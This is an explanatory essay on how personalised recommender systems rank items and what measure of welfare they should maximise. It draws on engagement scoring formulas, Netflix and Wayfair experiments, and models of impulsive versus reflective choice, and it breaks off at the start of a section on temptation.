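# How personalised recommender systems shape user choice and what welfare they should maximise

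## How a personalised recommender works and what it is told to maximise

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person from a larger pool. The items can be posts, films, songs, news stories, products or job advertisements. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook and TikTok, the home page of Netflix and the rows of suggested products on Amazon. Unlike a search engine, a recommender often works without a query, which is a large part of why it is useful. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that readers cannot search for news events they have not heard of.

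A personalised recommender ranks the options a user sees, and the user then chooses what to read, watch or buy. Engineers build it to maximise a quantity called the ranking objective. On most large platforms this is mainly engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits. Companies have wider aims, such as advertising revenue or users who are content and come back. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that these aims are little help in choosing a post for one user at one moment, because nobody has a good way to measure what a single post contributes to them. Engagement, by contrast, gives the company feedback on every post it shows.

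### One recommendation, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, is unusually open about how its recommender works. The company released the code behind its For You feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), a trade-press report. X (2026) publishes a description with the code, and the May 2026 version sets out the whole sequence.

When a user opens the feed, the system loads a record of what that user has liked, answered and shared, and of the accounts they follow. The item pool starts as every post on the network, which is far too many to examine closely, so a fast first pass, called retrieval, picks out candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find the others, one model converts the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system takes the posts whose numbers most closely match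 the user's. Narayanan reports that retrieval on a typical platform returns a few hundred items. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, blocked accounts, muted words and anything the user has already seen.

Next, a transformer (the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots) estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each candidate post. These actions include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on the post, as well as tapping "not interested", blocking the author and reporting the post. The estimates are based on past behaviour, roughly on how similar people responded to similar posts. The system then combines the fifteen probabilities into one score for each post, lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and displays the top ones.

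The models learn from a record of what users do with recommended items. This record is biased because people pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a click on the first post partly reflects its position. It also covers only the items that an earlier version of the system showed, so nobody knows how the user would have responded to the rest. Stray and colleagues add that most deployed recommenders are "myopic", meaning they rank by the user's predicted response to the next batch of items, though researchers are also working on training systems to satisfy users over long periods.

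*TGR* (2026) describes the chain of separate stages, from retrieval to final ranking, as the industry's common blueprint for a decade, and *OneTrans-V2* (2026) still treats it as the norm because it keeps response times short. Some firms are now replacing the chain with one model. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that a single model at Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking stages behind them, and that the number of active users rose by 1.41% in the test. Merging the stages did not settle what to maximise. The engineers trained the new model's ranking on scores from a larger "teacher" model to carry over the preferences of the existing production ranking.

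### The scoring formula

The usual way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability of that action)

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms. It describes such a sum as the core of the typical ranking algorithm, to which platforms often add hundreds of other terms and adjustments.

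Suppose a recommender can put either of two posts at the top of a user's feed. The figures in this example are invented and high by industry standards. In 2023, Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at less than 1% on most platforms.

| | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a comment | 15 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
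| **Score from likes and comments** | | **0.25** | **0.79** |
| Probability that the user calls the post worthwhile | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Score with the survey answer added** | | **1.45** | **1.19** |

When the score counts only likes and comments, post B ranks well ahead of post A because its 5% chance of a comment contributes 0.75, which outweighs everything else. Adding the predicted survey answer with a weight of 2 raises post A's score by 1.2 and post B's by only 0.4, which puts A first even though the user and the posts are the same. Any survey weight above 1.35 would also put A first, as would leaving the survey out and cutting the comment weight below 1.5.

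The weights therefore express a judgement about value, because they set how many likes a comment is worth and how much a person's opinion of a post counts against their tendency to react to it. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want to use data to find the weights that keep the most users coming back, which the industry calls retention, but have no agreed method. Experiments must be large and long, and comparisons of existing users mix up the effect of the weights with other differences between people. Even with a perfect method, a company would be assuming that retention is the right target.

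Some real weights are public. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula, introduced in 2018, counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. Narayanan recounts that Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, the formula Twitter published in 2023 valued a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered at 75. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan noted that Twitter kept these numbers outside the code because it changed them often. He also welcomed the fact that Twitter apparently did not predict whether users would linger on a post, since people linger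 on trashy posts that they would never share. X now includes lingering among the fifteen actions it predicts. Its description lists negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports, but not their sizes.

Talk of what a platform "maximises" can also refer to something other than this formula. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels:

- company-wide goals, such as daily users or revenue
- team goals, which staff check over six to twelve months against a group of users without the new features
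- the measures that decide, after a test of a week or two, whether a change goes live
- the terms in the ranking formula itself.

The levels can conflict. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and began demoting those posts. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so, according to Narayanan, Facebook deployed a weaker one. Facebook had used a behavioural measure, how often people opened the app, to limit the strength of a survey-based term in the formula.

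### From star ratings to clicks, watch time and surveys

Early recommenders asked people to rate things. In the mid-1990s, GroupLens had readers of the Usenet discussion boards rate posts with a single keystroke, and it predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix did much the same with star ratings. A rating is a stated preference, one that a person reports when asked. But most people would not rate every post or film, according to *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop by the non-profit Partnership on AI, and designers turned to signals such as clicks and purchases. These signals yield revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person does. *BPR* (2012) notes that such data are practical because they accumulate automatically, without users having to express their taste.

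YouTube ranked videos by click rate until 2012, and misleading thumbnails spread as a result. When it switched to a combination of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first, but retention rose over the longer run. Watch time is still a measure of behaviour, though, and people watch things they later regret.

Platforms have since brought stated preferences back through short surveys. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using surveys about individual items. Few users see a survey, so engineers train a model to predict how everyone else would answer and add the prediction to the formula as another term. These predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the 0.6 for post A above would in practice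 be a rough estimate.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asked Facebook users, in randomly chosen sessions, how well a short video matched their interests. Engineers reduced the five-point answers to two classes and trained a small model on top of the main model's existing predictions. By the survey's measure, 48.3% of the videos that the older rules had marked as matching a user's interests did match them; the new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. These are Meta's own figures. The survey also asks about interest, so a high rating doesn't show that the user thought the video was worth their time.

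Researchers disagree about how much to trust survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of the user's true satisfaction. Stray and colleagues are more careful, because wording and context can change the answers considerably and respondents lean towards answers that others would approve of.

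### Where a recommender can affect a choice

Inclusion matters most, because users cannot choose an item that retrieval left out. Order matters almost as much. Instagram reported that in 2016 people saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so ranking a post low enough had the same effect as leaving it out.

Defaults are the settings a user gets without changing anything, such as which feed opens and which weights apply. Few people change them, so most use the system in its default form. One possible default is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without personalised ranking. Narayanan points out that a chronological feed is also an algorithm and is not neutral either.

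The rating displayed beside an item can also influence the choice. *Simple Surveys* (2019) explains that Netflix replaced its five-star display with a "percentage match" to signal that the figure was a personal prediction, not an average of other people's opinions. A viewer who mistakes the prediction for an average will think a film is widely acclaimed when the figure only estimates how well it suits that viewer. Netflix and Spotify found that telling people why they were getting a recommendation made it more persuasive.

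Repetition is harder for engineers to handle because the formula scores each item separately. X deliberately keeps each post's score independent of the other candidates, so the prediction step does not prevent ten similar posts in a row. A later rule thins out repeated authors, but not repeated themes. Stray and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless one at a time but perhaps should not be shown in an endless stream to someone with an eating disorder.

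### Personal AI assistants

A personal AI assistant is a conversational AI system that advises or acts for one user, often with stored information about them. Someone who asks an assistant where to take their parents for dinner is in much the same position as someone scrolling through restaurant suggestions. In both cases, a system narrows down a town's hundreds of restaurants for one person by a standard that person did not set.

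A feed is a list, so the user can scroll past the first item, but an assistant often gives a single answer that names one or two restaurants with reasons. The user does not see the other restaurants, and the answer's wording can itself make an option attractive. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, thought it "not far-fetched" that a recommender would one day generate content as well as select it, as an assistant now does in every reply.

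In dialogue, a user can object that a restaurant is too expensive or ask what else there is, which a feed rarely allows. These replies convey preferences in far more detail than a like does. Dialogue also gives the assistant more opportunities to press a suggestion. Many assistants have a memory, which is the set of facts and preferences they store about a user and apply in later conversations, for example that the user's mother is vegetarian. Assistant memory serves the same purpose as a feed's history of clicks. Some assistants can also book the restaurant, in which case the user may never compare the options. An assistant's standard for a good answer comes largely from its training and instructions, so there is usually no table of weights to inspect.

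Arguments about both feeds and assistants depend on three questions. How much do selection, order and wording shape choices that feel free to the people making them? What is welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes, and should a ranking objective measure it by clicks, survey answers or something else? Who controls the system, given that a company normally sets the objective and holds the data, while the user can change some settings or leave?

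## The view that people's choices are the best measure of their welfare

The simplest view is that a recommender should maximise whatever its users choose. This view treats revealed preference as the standard of welfare. If a viewer who could watch anything picks a dating show, it implies that the show was the best option for her that evening and that a ranking that made it easy to find served her well. Some defenders hold that welfare is getting what one prefers. Others claim only that choices are the best evidence of welfare an outsider can get. This weaker claim is harder to refute, because a few bad choices don't disprove it and a critic has to name better evidence.

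### The case for trusting choices

A user knows things about herself that no designer knows, such as how tired she is, who she is watching with and whether she has had enough of crime dramas this week. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment by Guy Aridor and others on the film site MovieLens, gives this some support. Users saw a film's title and poster and predicted the rating they would give it. On average, their predictions equalled the ratings they gave after watching, although the errors were larger for films they felt unsure about.

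Choices also cost something. Two hours spent on one film are two hours lost to everything else, whereas a survey answer is free.

Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States, too many for anyone to compare. A recommender that puts suitable titles first saves the viewer time and shows her things she would have missed, without anyone deciding what she ought to like. If the suggestions are poor, she can search for herself or cancel.

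Finally, any other standard requires someone to overrule the user's choices. A company that keeps showing documentaries to people who keep picking dating shows is claiming to know what is good for them better than they do. That is paternalism, and users have reason to doubt the company's judgement because it has its own commercial interests.

### How economists turn choices into dollars

Economists measure what people gain from a set of options by consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. With a standard model of choice called the logit, the formula is:

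consumer surplus = (1/α) ln(1 + Σ exp V_j)

- V_j is the average value of option j to the user, after subtracting the burden of its price, in arbitrary units of utility.
- exp is the exponential function, and Σ adds up exp V_j over all the options on offer.
- The 1 stands for choosing nothing, which has a value of zero by convention, and exp 0 is 1.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- α is the utility of one more dollar, so dividing by it converts utility into dollars.

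The formula assumes that a user values each option j at V_j plus a random amount for mood and circumstance, and chooses the option with the highest total. If the random amounts follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, the probability that she chooses option j is exp V_j divided by (1 + Σ exp V_k), where the sum runs over all the options. The expected value of her best option is then the logarithm in the formula, plus a constant that cancels when comparing two sets of options. Economists infer the V's from how often people choose each option, and α from how much those choices change when prices change.

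Suppose a shop shows everyone the same three products, each worth 1 unit of utility to a certain shopper, and then replaces them with three chosen for her, worth 2, 1.5 and 1. Let α be 0.5 per dollar, so one unit is worth $2.

| | Values of the three options | Chance that she buys nothing | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same options for everyone | 1, 1, 1 | 10.9% | $4.43 |
| Personalised options | 2, 1.5, 1 | 6.4% | $5.49 |

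Personalisation is worth about $1.06 to her each time she chooses.

The last two columns contain the same information. In this model the surplus equals −(1/α) times the logarithm of the chance that she chooses nothing, so her surplus rises exactly when she becomes more likely to choose something. For a single user with a fixed α, the set of options that maximises this surplus therefore also maximises the probability of a purchase or a play. This gives a reasonable economic argument for using engagement, in this narrow sense, as a measure of welfare, but every doubt about inferring welfare from engagement also applies to the formula.

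Someone who trusts people's choices need not rank products by clicks, because people click on what looks good before they know whether it is. *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* models shoppers who learn a product's quality only by inspecting it, and concludes that a shop wanting to maximise consumer surplus should promote "diamonds in the rough", products that are much better than they look. Few shoppers would click on such products unprompted, so a ranking based on predicted clicks could easily place them near the bottom.

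### What recommendations add at Netflix

A recommender's contribution is hard to measure because it recommends things people were likely to choose anyway. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the recommender's effect from users' existing preferences for a random sample of about two million American Netflix users over 35 days in early 2025. Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and the sixth was a paid contractor.

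Their model is a logit in which a user each day picks one of the roughly 7,000 titles or nothing. Besides a random term, a title's value has two parts. The first is the match between the title's characteristics, which the model learns from what people watch, and the user's current tastes, which it computes from her viewing history. The second is a bonus if the title appears among her recommendations, with separate bonuses for the large banner, the top 25 positions and the top 100. The researchers could estimate these bonuses because Netflix varies its recommendations partly at random to learn. Two users with the same history can therefore see different titles, and the difference in what they watch reflects the recommendations.

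This assumes that the researchers could account for everything else the system knew about each user, so they checked the model against an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed eight groups of about a million users more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from others. When people watched less of the titles Netflix had held back, they replaced some of that viewing with other titles and watched less overall. The model's predictions of these changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

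The researchers then used the model to simulate cruder recommenders. Engagement here means the chance that a user plays anything on a given day.

| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

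Matrix factorisation matches users to titles by comparing lists of numbers, much as X's retrieval step does. Netflix used a version of it about ten years earlier. The concentration figure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, which rises when viewing is concentrated on fewer titles. The 4% could be too high, since the simulation used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation. Zielnicki and colleagues think the estimated losses are more likely too small, because the simulation doesn't account for users coming to trust a worse recommender less.

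Even if recommendations were random, viewing days would fall by only 16%. People could still search and continue series they had already started.

The study also compares a user to whom Netflix recommends a title with an average user to whom it does not. The first is much more likely to watch it, and the researchers split the gap into three parts:

- Selection, 51.3%: the people who get the recommendation would have been likelier to watch the title without it.
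- Exposure, 6.8%: a recommendation makes even an average user likelier to watch.
- Targeting, 41.9%: a recommendation has more effect on the people who get it than it would have on an average user.

Just over half of the gap, then, is not caused by the recommendation. Targeting accounts for about 86% of the rest. Defenders of revealed preference can cite this result, because it suggests that recommendations work mainly by reaching the right people and only slightly by pushing titles in front of everyone. Exposure still matters, though, because a recommendation roughly triples an average user's small chance of watching a title.

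The targeting figure calls for some caution because the model gives every user the same bonus for a given title in a given position. In a logit model, a bonus that triples the odds raises a 1% chance of watching by about two percentage points, but a 0.1% chance by only 0.2. Much of what the study calls targeting therefore comes from the system's success at finding people who were already more likely to watch a title. The model has no term for how easily a user is swayed, so the split can't show whether Netflix also finds users who are unusually easy to sway.

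Zielnicki and colleagues do not estimate the value of recommendations to users. The bonus combines different things a recommendation might do, such as making a viewer aware of a title or signalling that it would suit her, and these have different implications for welfare. Subscribers also pay a flat fee rather than a price per title, so there is no price variation from which to estimate α. The researchers expect higher retention to reflect greater welfare, but present their results as the value of recommendations to the firm.

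A second Netflix study is relevant to whether the additional viewing is any good. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees, report a 60-day test on 8.56 million subscribers in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every later improvement. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days with at least one play by 0.21%. Viewing became 1.2% less concentrated as people moved from the top 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, though the least popular half hardly gained.

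Users with the improved system also watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of plays that lasted 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share with a thumbs-up, while the shares at 15 and 45 minutes did not change detectably. Aridor and colleagues suggest that users had added some marginal titles they would otherwise have skipped, though their data couldn't settle whether the newly played titles were better or worse. On a revealed-preference standard, these marginal plays are still gains, because the user preferred them to turning Netflix off. They are less certain to be gains if welfare is measured by what the time spent watching was worth to the user.

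### Evidence from after the choice

Furniture is a better test than films in one respect, because people can return it. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, ran an experiment on 9 million shoppers at Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer where Zuber works. For two years, one group saw rankings based on their own browsing and the other saw bestsellers. Shoppers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a purchase and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. If personalisation had merely led people to buy things they didn't want, returns should have gone up. Korganbekova and Zuber also used a model of how people search to estimate that deleting browsing histories after seven days would cut consumer welfare from $25 to $18.

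A retailer can rank products by its own profit margin. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, 2023) tests for this with another randomised experiment at Wayfair. Personalised rankings led people to search and buy more than bestseller rankings did. The objective inferred from the personalised rankings gave some weight to profit. Consumer surplus still rose substantially, because Wayfair's objective overlapped enough with shoppers' interests, though the two were not the same.

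The MovieLens experiment comes closest to showing how a recommendation changes a choice. MovieLens is non-commercial and doesn't stream films, so its operators have little reason to slant its suggestions. For each of 1,006 users, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. In each group, they randomly picked one film that the site could recommend, one that it could only show in a survey, and one that it left alone. Among groups with a film that the site had shown or recommended, users watched about 1.2% of the films left alone. Appearing in the survey added 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured watching, and eligibility for recommendation added a further 1.3 to 1.8.

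Since users had seen both kinds of film, awareness alone can't explain the further increase. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* attributes it largely to the information a recommendation gives people about how much they would like a film. The evidence on beliefs is weaker than that conclusion suggests. On average, recommendations did not move users' expectations towards the site's predicted ratings; they did so only for films a user had been unsure about. Information would help most with these films, but a slanted recommendation would also do the most damage, because an unsure user has little to weigh against it.

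### When a choice is not evidence of a gain

Economists estimate the V's in the surplus formula from people's choices, so the formula measures welfare accurately only to the extent that people choose what is better for them. Suppose the shop in the earlier example, with three products worth 1 each, puts the first at the top of the page. Shoppers now choose it as if it were worth 2, and the share who buy it rises from 30% to 53%. An economist who sees only these purchases would record a gain of $0.82 per choice.

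Whether that is right depends on how the top position influenced shoppers. If it gave them true information that made the product worth more to them, the gain may be real. If it only drew their attention, the product is still worth 1, and some shoppers bought it who would have been happier with another product or with nothing. Valuing their purchases at what the products were actually worth then turns the gain of $0.82 into a loss of $0.24. The purchases are identical in the two cases, so distinguishing them requires other data, such as returns or beliefs recorded before and after.

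Rankings can lead people to make bad choices. *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (Human and Jones, 2024), a study published by the British government, found that commercially focused rankings led people to overspend compared with rankings designed for consumers, and even with a random order. Someone who treated those purchases as revealed preferences would conclude that people preferred the more expensive products.

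Lapses of self-control raise the same difficulty, even without any trick in the ranking. A viewer who meant to sleep at eleven and starts another episode at midnight has revealed a preference for the episode. She also revealed a preference for sleep by setting an alarm, and the formula provides no way to choose between the two. Some models split such a user into two selves with different preferences. A defender can answer that most evenings are not like this, which is probably true, but the viewing record doesn't show how often people regret their use, so experiments are needed to measure it. The problem is likely to be worse where the next item starts automatically than where the user has to pay for something, such as a sofa.

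Even when every choice is sound, higher prices can reduce what shoppers gain from personalisation. The $1.06 gain in the earlier example assumed that prices do not change. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* argues that personalised rankings may lead sellers' pricing algorithms to charge more, because a shopper who finds her best match at the top has less reason to look further for a cheaper one. In the example, a rise of about $1.16 in the price of each product would eliminate her gain.

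### Whether users who leave correct the error

The usual reply is that people don't keep making mistakes of this kind. A shopper who keeps buying things she doesn't like will stop coming back, and a viewer who keeps wasting her evenings will cancel her subscription. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to give less weight to choices they regret. Morozov and colleagues offer this incentive as an explanation for their finding that Wayfair's ranking helped consumers, even though the company could have promoted its most profitable products more heavily. YouTube's switch from optimising for clicks to optimising for watch time, which improved retention, is also consistent with this explanation.

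This is a good argument against the crudest abuses, but it is weaker against small or gradual ones. Suppose a subscriber values a streaming service at $30 a month and pays $20. Worse rankings could reduce its value to her by up to $10 a month before she had any reason to cancel. Her staying shows that the whole service, including its catalogue, is worth more to her than its price, but it is little evidence of whether the ranking is as good as it could be. She also doesn't know how her evenings would have gone with another ranking, so she may blame the films, or herself, when she is disappointed.

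The company also has trouble detecting the effect. The Netflix test needed 60 days and more than eight million people to measure changes of a few tenths of a percent, but most platforms decide on a new feature after a week or two. A change that immediately increases plays but causes a few people to leave the next year will usually look like a success.

Staying with a service is itself a choice, so it is open to the same doubts as the choices it is supposed to check. A person who opens an app every night out of habit and wishes she didn't still scores highly on retention. Others stay because their friends or their data are there. Retention is most convincing as a sign of welfare where leaving is easy, a good rival exists and customers can tell what they got. These conditions fit buying a dining chair better than scrolling through a feed.

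## The view that welfare is what people would endorse on reflection

A second view measures welfare by considered preference, which is what a person would want on reflection. On this view, users are still the judges of their own good, but they often do things they would not choose if they thought about it. Their behaviour is therefore only a rough guide to their judgement, and a system that follows their behaviour may serve their impulses instead.

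*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a recommender system to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that she wants more and refills it. She eats the second bowl too, and goes home wishing she had eaten fewer chips. The host has no commercial motive and only wants to please her, but he mistakenly infers what she wants from what she does.

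The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as watching another video. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wishing one did not want another video. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wants to act on his desire to abstain, while the other is content to be an addict. Both take the drug, but only the second endorses what he does. Similarly, two people may each scroll for two hours and leave identical records, even though only one is happy with how she spent the evening.

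Frankfurt was writing about free will, so his distinction doesn't show that people's lives go better when they act on the desires they endorse. Second-order desires can also be mistaken. Someone brought up to be ashamed of pop music may wish she didn't enjoy it, but might drop that wish if she thought about where it came from. The view therefore has to rely on what survives reflection, not simply on second-order desires.

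### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the party into a mathematical model of a person scrolling through a feed. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. She also has an outside option, such as reading or sleeping, worth W for each item's worth of time. A visit goes like this:

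1. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, taking into account everything it expects to happen there, including its own lapses.
2. While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and watching the item costs W in lost time. After each item, there is a probability of 1 − q that it has had enough. Later items are then worth nothing to it.
3. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

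The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W on each. After that she would rather leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. She therefore watches another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

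considered value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Higher moreishness increases p/(1 − p), which lengthens the session and reduces its considered value. If the content becomes more moreish but no better, engagement therefore rises as welfare falls. Once the considered value of a visit is negative, the reflective self stops opening the app, and engagement drops abruptly to zero.

Suppose W is 1 and q is 0.5. In the table's third column, the value of an item, v, is fixed at 3. In the fourth, v rises as items become more moreish.

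| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Considered value if v = 3 | Considered value if v = 3 + 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 | 0 |

With v fixed at 3 and p at 0.75, the user gains 4 from the first two items and loses 3 on the next three, for a net gain of 1. A company that measured only session length would see it triple, from 2 items to 6, and then lose the user with little warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is highest exactly where considered value reaches zero.

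Real users may be less well protected than users in the model, where the reflective self has full control over opening the app and correctly predicts how the visit will go. Someone who opens an app out of habit, or underestimates how long she will stay, could keep using it even though each visit leaves her worse off.

### When more engagement helps

Engineers can rarely change moreishness alone. A funnier video may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching, as in the fourth column. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the combinations of p, q and v that the available content allows. When engineers change visible features of the feed, such as its mix of topics, the feed moves to a different combination, but they can't see p, q or v directly.

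In the fourth column, engagement and considered value rise together until p reaches 0.5. Above 0.5, engagement keeps rising but considered value falls. For p up to 0.8, session lengths are the same whether v is fixed or rising, so an engineer can't use them to tell which column describes the platform's content.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and considered value can diverge in only two ways. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the best content, like chips. Or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising considered value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

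Other data can help to distinguish content people consume on impulse from content they value on reflection. If a change makes visits longer but fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish, or harder to stop consuming. A suggested break gives users a chance to reflect, so if many leave as soon as one appears, they were probably staying on impulse. Autoplay makes reflection less likely, so if it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

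### What a click leaves out

Engagement can miss what users value even when they never act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) analyses a model in which users always pick the option that is worth most to them at the time, but a click counts the same whether the user slightly prefers an item or loves it.

In each round, the system shows two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user, and picking neither is worth 0. Niche items are worth a lot to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, with an average of 0 across all users. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. Random variation in these values makes choices uncertain, as in the logit model.

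When fans are rare enough, showing everyone two popular items every time maximises engagement. Users then pick something in about 84% of rounds, but the system never identifies the fans.

The alternative is a rule called PEAR, which starts by showing the user one popular and one niche item. If she picks the niche item, the system raises its estimate of the chance that she is a fan; otherwise it lowers the estimate. It keeps showing the mixed pair until the estimate falls below the share of fans in the population, then switches permanently to two popular items.

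Fans nearly always pick the niche item, so they keep getting it. Most other users don't pick it in the first round and see only popular items from then on. For them, the mixed pair reduces the chance of picking anything from about 84% to 76%, but usually for only one round, which matters little over long-term use. If the platform gives each round 99% of the weight of the one before, PEAR has 0.12% less engagement than the engagement-maximising policy and 53.4% more utility. If only the current round counts, PEAR has 10.6% less engagement and 29.3% more utility.

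The large gain depends on how the model defines fans. A niche item worth 99 to one user in a hundred adds about 1 per round when averaged over all users, compared with the 1.86 that everyone gets from two popular items. If fans are rarer, the model assigns niche items a higher value for each fan, so the average gain hardly changes. Almost everyone else loses slightly. Besbes and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with other distributions of tastes, as long as strong fans were rare. The 53% is not an estimate for any real platform. More generally, a system showing several items can use one position to explore with little loss, because the user can still pick a familiar item from another.

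PEAR also shows a limit of reflection. A user who has never come across a niche item can't work out by thinking alone that she would love it, and sometimes she has to try it first.

### Estimating considered preferences

The most direct way to learn what people would endorse is to ask them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy brief *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats the preferences people express through controls and settings as the best evidence, where they exist. Otherwise, it suggests using the accounts people follow, surveys, or predictions based on survey answers. It also proposes panels in which a small group of users discusses at length what the recommender should aim for.

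Engineers can use survey answers as a training target, as Meta did with its question about short videos. Experiments have compared rankings based on behaviour with rankings based on stated preferences. But a hasty survey answer, like behaviour, may differ from what a person would say on reflection.

Another method uses psychology to infer preferences from behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) compares this to sonar. A submarine's sonar measures only how long a sound takes to return. Engineers can convert that time into a distance because they have a physical theory of how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. To infer preferences from clicks, designers need a similar theory of how preferences produce clicks.

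More data can't replace that theory. The paper describes a hypothetical "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. She loves tortilla chips and used to buy only small bags to limit herself, but the pantry gradually replaces them with large ones, which she finishes. With more data, the pantry would predict her eating more accurately and still order too many chips.

Some actions are more automatic than others, which gives one clue to what people would endorse on reflection. People click quickly, but reading an article to the end usually takes more deliberation. If a type of post attracts many clicks but is rarely read to the end, the clicks probably overstate how much people want it. Commenting can also be deliberate, although an angry reply may be as impulsive as a click.

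Kleinberg and Mullainathan support this with a 2022 audit of Facebook. The main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the United States or another religion in India, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. Yet users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. The researchers found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

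Giving more weight to deliberate actions should therefore bring a ranking closer to users' considered preferences. But even the most deliberate recorded action may differ from what a user would endorse on reflection, and designers would need a model to estimate that difference. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledged that most of the necessary methods did not yet exist.

Return visits are another clue to what people would endorse on reflection, because in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether to make a visit, while impulse prolongs it. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a related idea to decide when to suggest breaks. In its model, people return more often after valuable content, but long use reduces their interest. The earlier doubts about retention also apply to return visits.

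### Recommending what people will actually choose

A system that knew what users would value on reflection could still fail if it recommended only that. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes how one of its authors ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

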